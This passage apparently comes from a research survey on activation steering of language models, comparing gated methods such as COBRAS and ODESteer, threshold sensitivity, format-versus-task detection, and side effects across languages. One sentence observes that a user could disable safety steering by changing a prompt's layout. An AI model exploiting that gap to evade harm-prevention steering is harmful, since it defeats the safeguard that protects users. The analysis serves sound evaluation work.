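| ODESteer | 62.5 | 58.2 | 49.5 |
| Spherical Steering | 63.5 | 61.7 | 47.3 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 63.6 | 47.7 |

The gate lowered True×Info by 1.8 to 4.5 points. It also removed ODESteer's small lead over CAA and cut COBRAS's lead over Spherical Steering from 4.6 points to 1.9. A plain mean difference with a gate is therefore a strong baseline. It keeps most of the gain in truthfulness, does no measurable harm on these two outside tests and needs only the recorded activations.

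However, the result depends heavily on the threshold. The next table shows single runs of COBRAS with the gate at different quantiles.

| Quantile | Llama, True×Info | Llama, GSM8K, % | Mistral, True×Info | Mistral, GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
| 0.95 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 37.1 | 36.2 |
| 0.98 | 65.5 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| 0.995 | 69.2 | 11.6 | 59.5 | 36.4 |

On Llama, raising the quantile from 0.98 to 0.995 cuts accuracy on mathematics from 47.5 to 11.6 per cent, and increasing the number of neighbours from 32 to 256 cuts it to 15.1 per cent. On Mistral, the default threshold instead blocks so much steering that True×Info reaches only 42.7, compared with 36.9 without steering and 66.4 with ungated COBRAS. Gating loses little of the gain from steering on Llama, but it would need a new threshold to do the same on Mistral.

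A mismatch in the calibration explains much of this. The reference radius comes from activations recorded after a question and its answer, but the gate measures a prompt that has no answer yet, so prompts of any kind look unusual. On Llama, the median TruthfulQA prompt falls at the 96th percentile of the reference distances and the median GSM8K prompt at the 99.2nd, so a useful threshold has to fall within a range of about three percentiles. The support gate compares prompts with prompts, which is probably why its losses on mathematics grow more gradually.

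### Does a gate recognise the task or the format?

A gate may respond to the layout of a prompt more than to its subject. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts each contained five worked examples in their own format, and neither looked like a TruthfulQA prompt. A rule that checked only the layout could separate these tests perfectly.

Natural Questions and TriviaQA give some evidence on this because Dalili and colleagues presented both with the same instruction as TruthfulQA. The table shows the chance that a random prompt from each outside test has a lower support score than a random TruthfulQA prompt. A value of 50 per cent would mean that the score does not separate the two tests. The last column gives the average share of steering that the gate lets through at p = 0.7. Each cell gives Llama first, then Mistral.

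| Test | Same format as TruthfulQA | Separation, % | Steering kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Yes | 83.8 / 94.9 | 49.9 / 15.9 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 89.9 / 91.7 | 30.5 / 25.1 |
| GSM8K | No | 97.8 / 100.0 | 7.3 / 0.0 |
| MMLU | No | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / <0.1 |

The score separates TruthfulQA even from tests that share its instruction, so it must pick up something besides that format, such as the subject or style of the questions. But the separation is weaker for these tests, and on Llama the gate lets through between a third and a half of the steering. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that the GSM8K and MMLU results reflect a change of both task and format.

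A cleaner test would put arithmetic questions into the TruthfulQA layout and truthfulness questions into the GSM8K layout. Without it, we don't know how well the gate would protect arithmetic when someone types a sum as a plain question. The reverse error, failing to steer when steering is needed, could matter more for safety. If steering were used to prevent harmful answers, a user might be able to switch it off by changing the prompt's layout.

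*FineSteer* (2026) also decides whether to steer before it chooses a vector. COBRAS does too when its gate is fully closed, returning the activation unchanged without computing a direction. The nearest-neighbour gate instead shrinks an edit that has already been computed. Deciding first saves computation on prompts that need no steering. In either order, an experimenter can test the gate separately from the direction, which is useful because either can fail while the other works. On Mistral, for example, the default nearest-neighbour gate blocked a direction that worked well.

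### Side effects by type of method

In the evaluation suite from October 2026, Yang and colleagues measure damage much more broadly. They track eleven side effects in two Gemma 2 models: fluency, relevance to the instruction, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, strict instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, how often harmful requests succeed, and how often the model refuses harmless ones. They convert each change to a fraction of that measure's range and average the eleven, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten points on a 100-point scale.

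For nearly every method with adjustable strength, the composite rose with the intended effect. A-PSR, the strongest steering method in the suite, had composites of 0.11 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.12 on the 9-billion-parameter model.

Methods that compute a direction from activation statistics, including the mean difference, principal components and Spherical Steering, generally did more damage to other tasks for the same steering effect than methods that learn their intervention by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because learning provides feedback about the task, whereas averaging activations does not limit what else will change.

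Their group of learned methods, however, includes linear probes and ODESteer, which learn to classify activations and get no feedback from the text the model writes. On the larger model, both did worse than the mean difference. The advantage of learning therefore seems to come from methods such as A-PSR that train the intervention on its effect on the model.

Prompting had the best balance between effect and damage. To check whether this depended on weighting the eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 per cent of them, on both models, no other method had both a stronger effect and less damage than prompting. When the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89 per cent on the smaller model and 92 per cent on the larger. The choice of measures matters more for ranking the steering methods among themselves.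 In particular, rankings based on refusal of harmless requests often differed from those based on the other measures.

Side effects also grew when the prompts were not in English. The suite trained each method on English examples and tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model. Changes are in points on a scale from 0 to 2, first for English and then averaged over the other languages.

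| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The mean difference had the same effect on the concept in both conditions but did more than twice the damage. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

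These results show a problem with gates that switch steering off for unfamiliar prompts. A Korean prompt is unlike English contrastive data, so such a gate might well switch steering off, which would prevent the damage but also remove an effect that still worked. Distance from the contrastive data can't distinguish this case from the GSM8K one, where steering did harm without any benefit.
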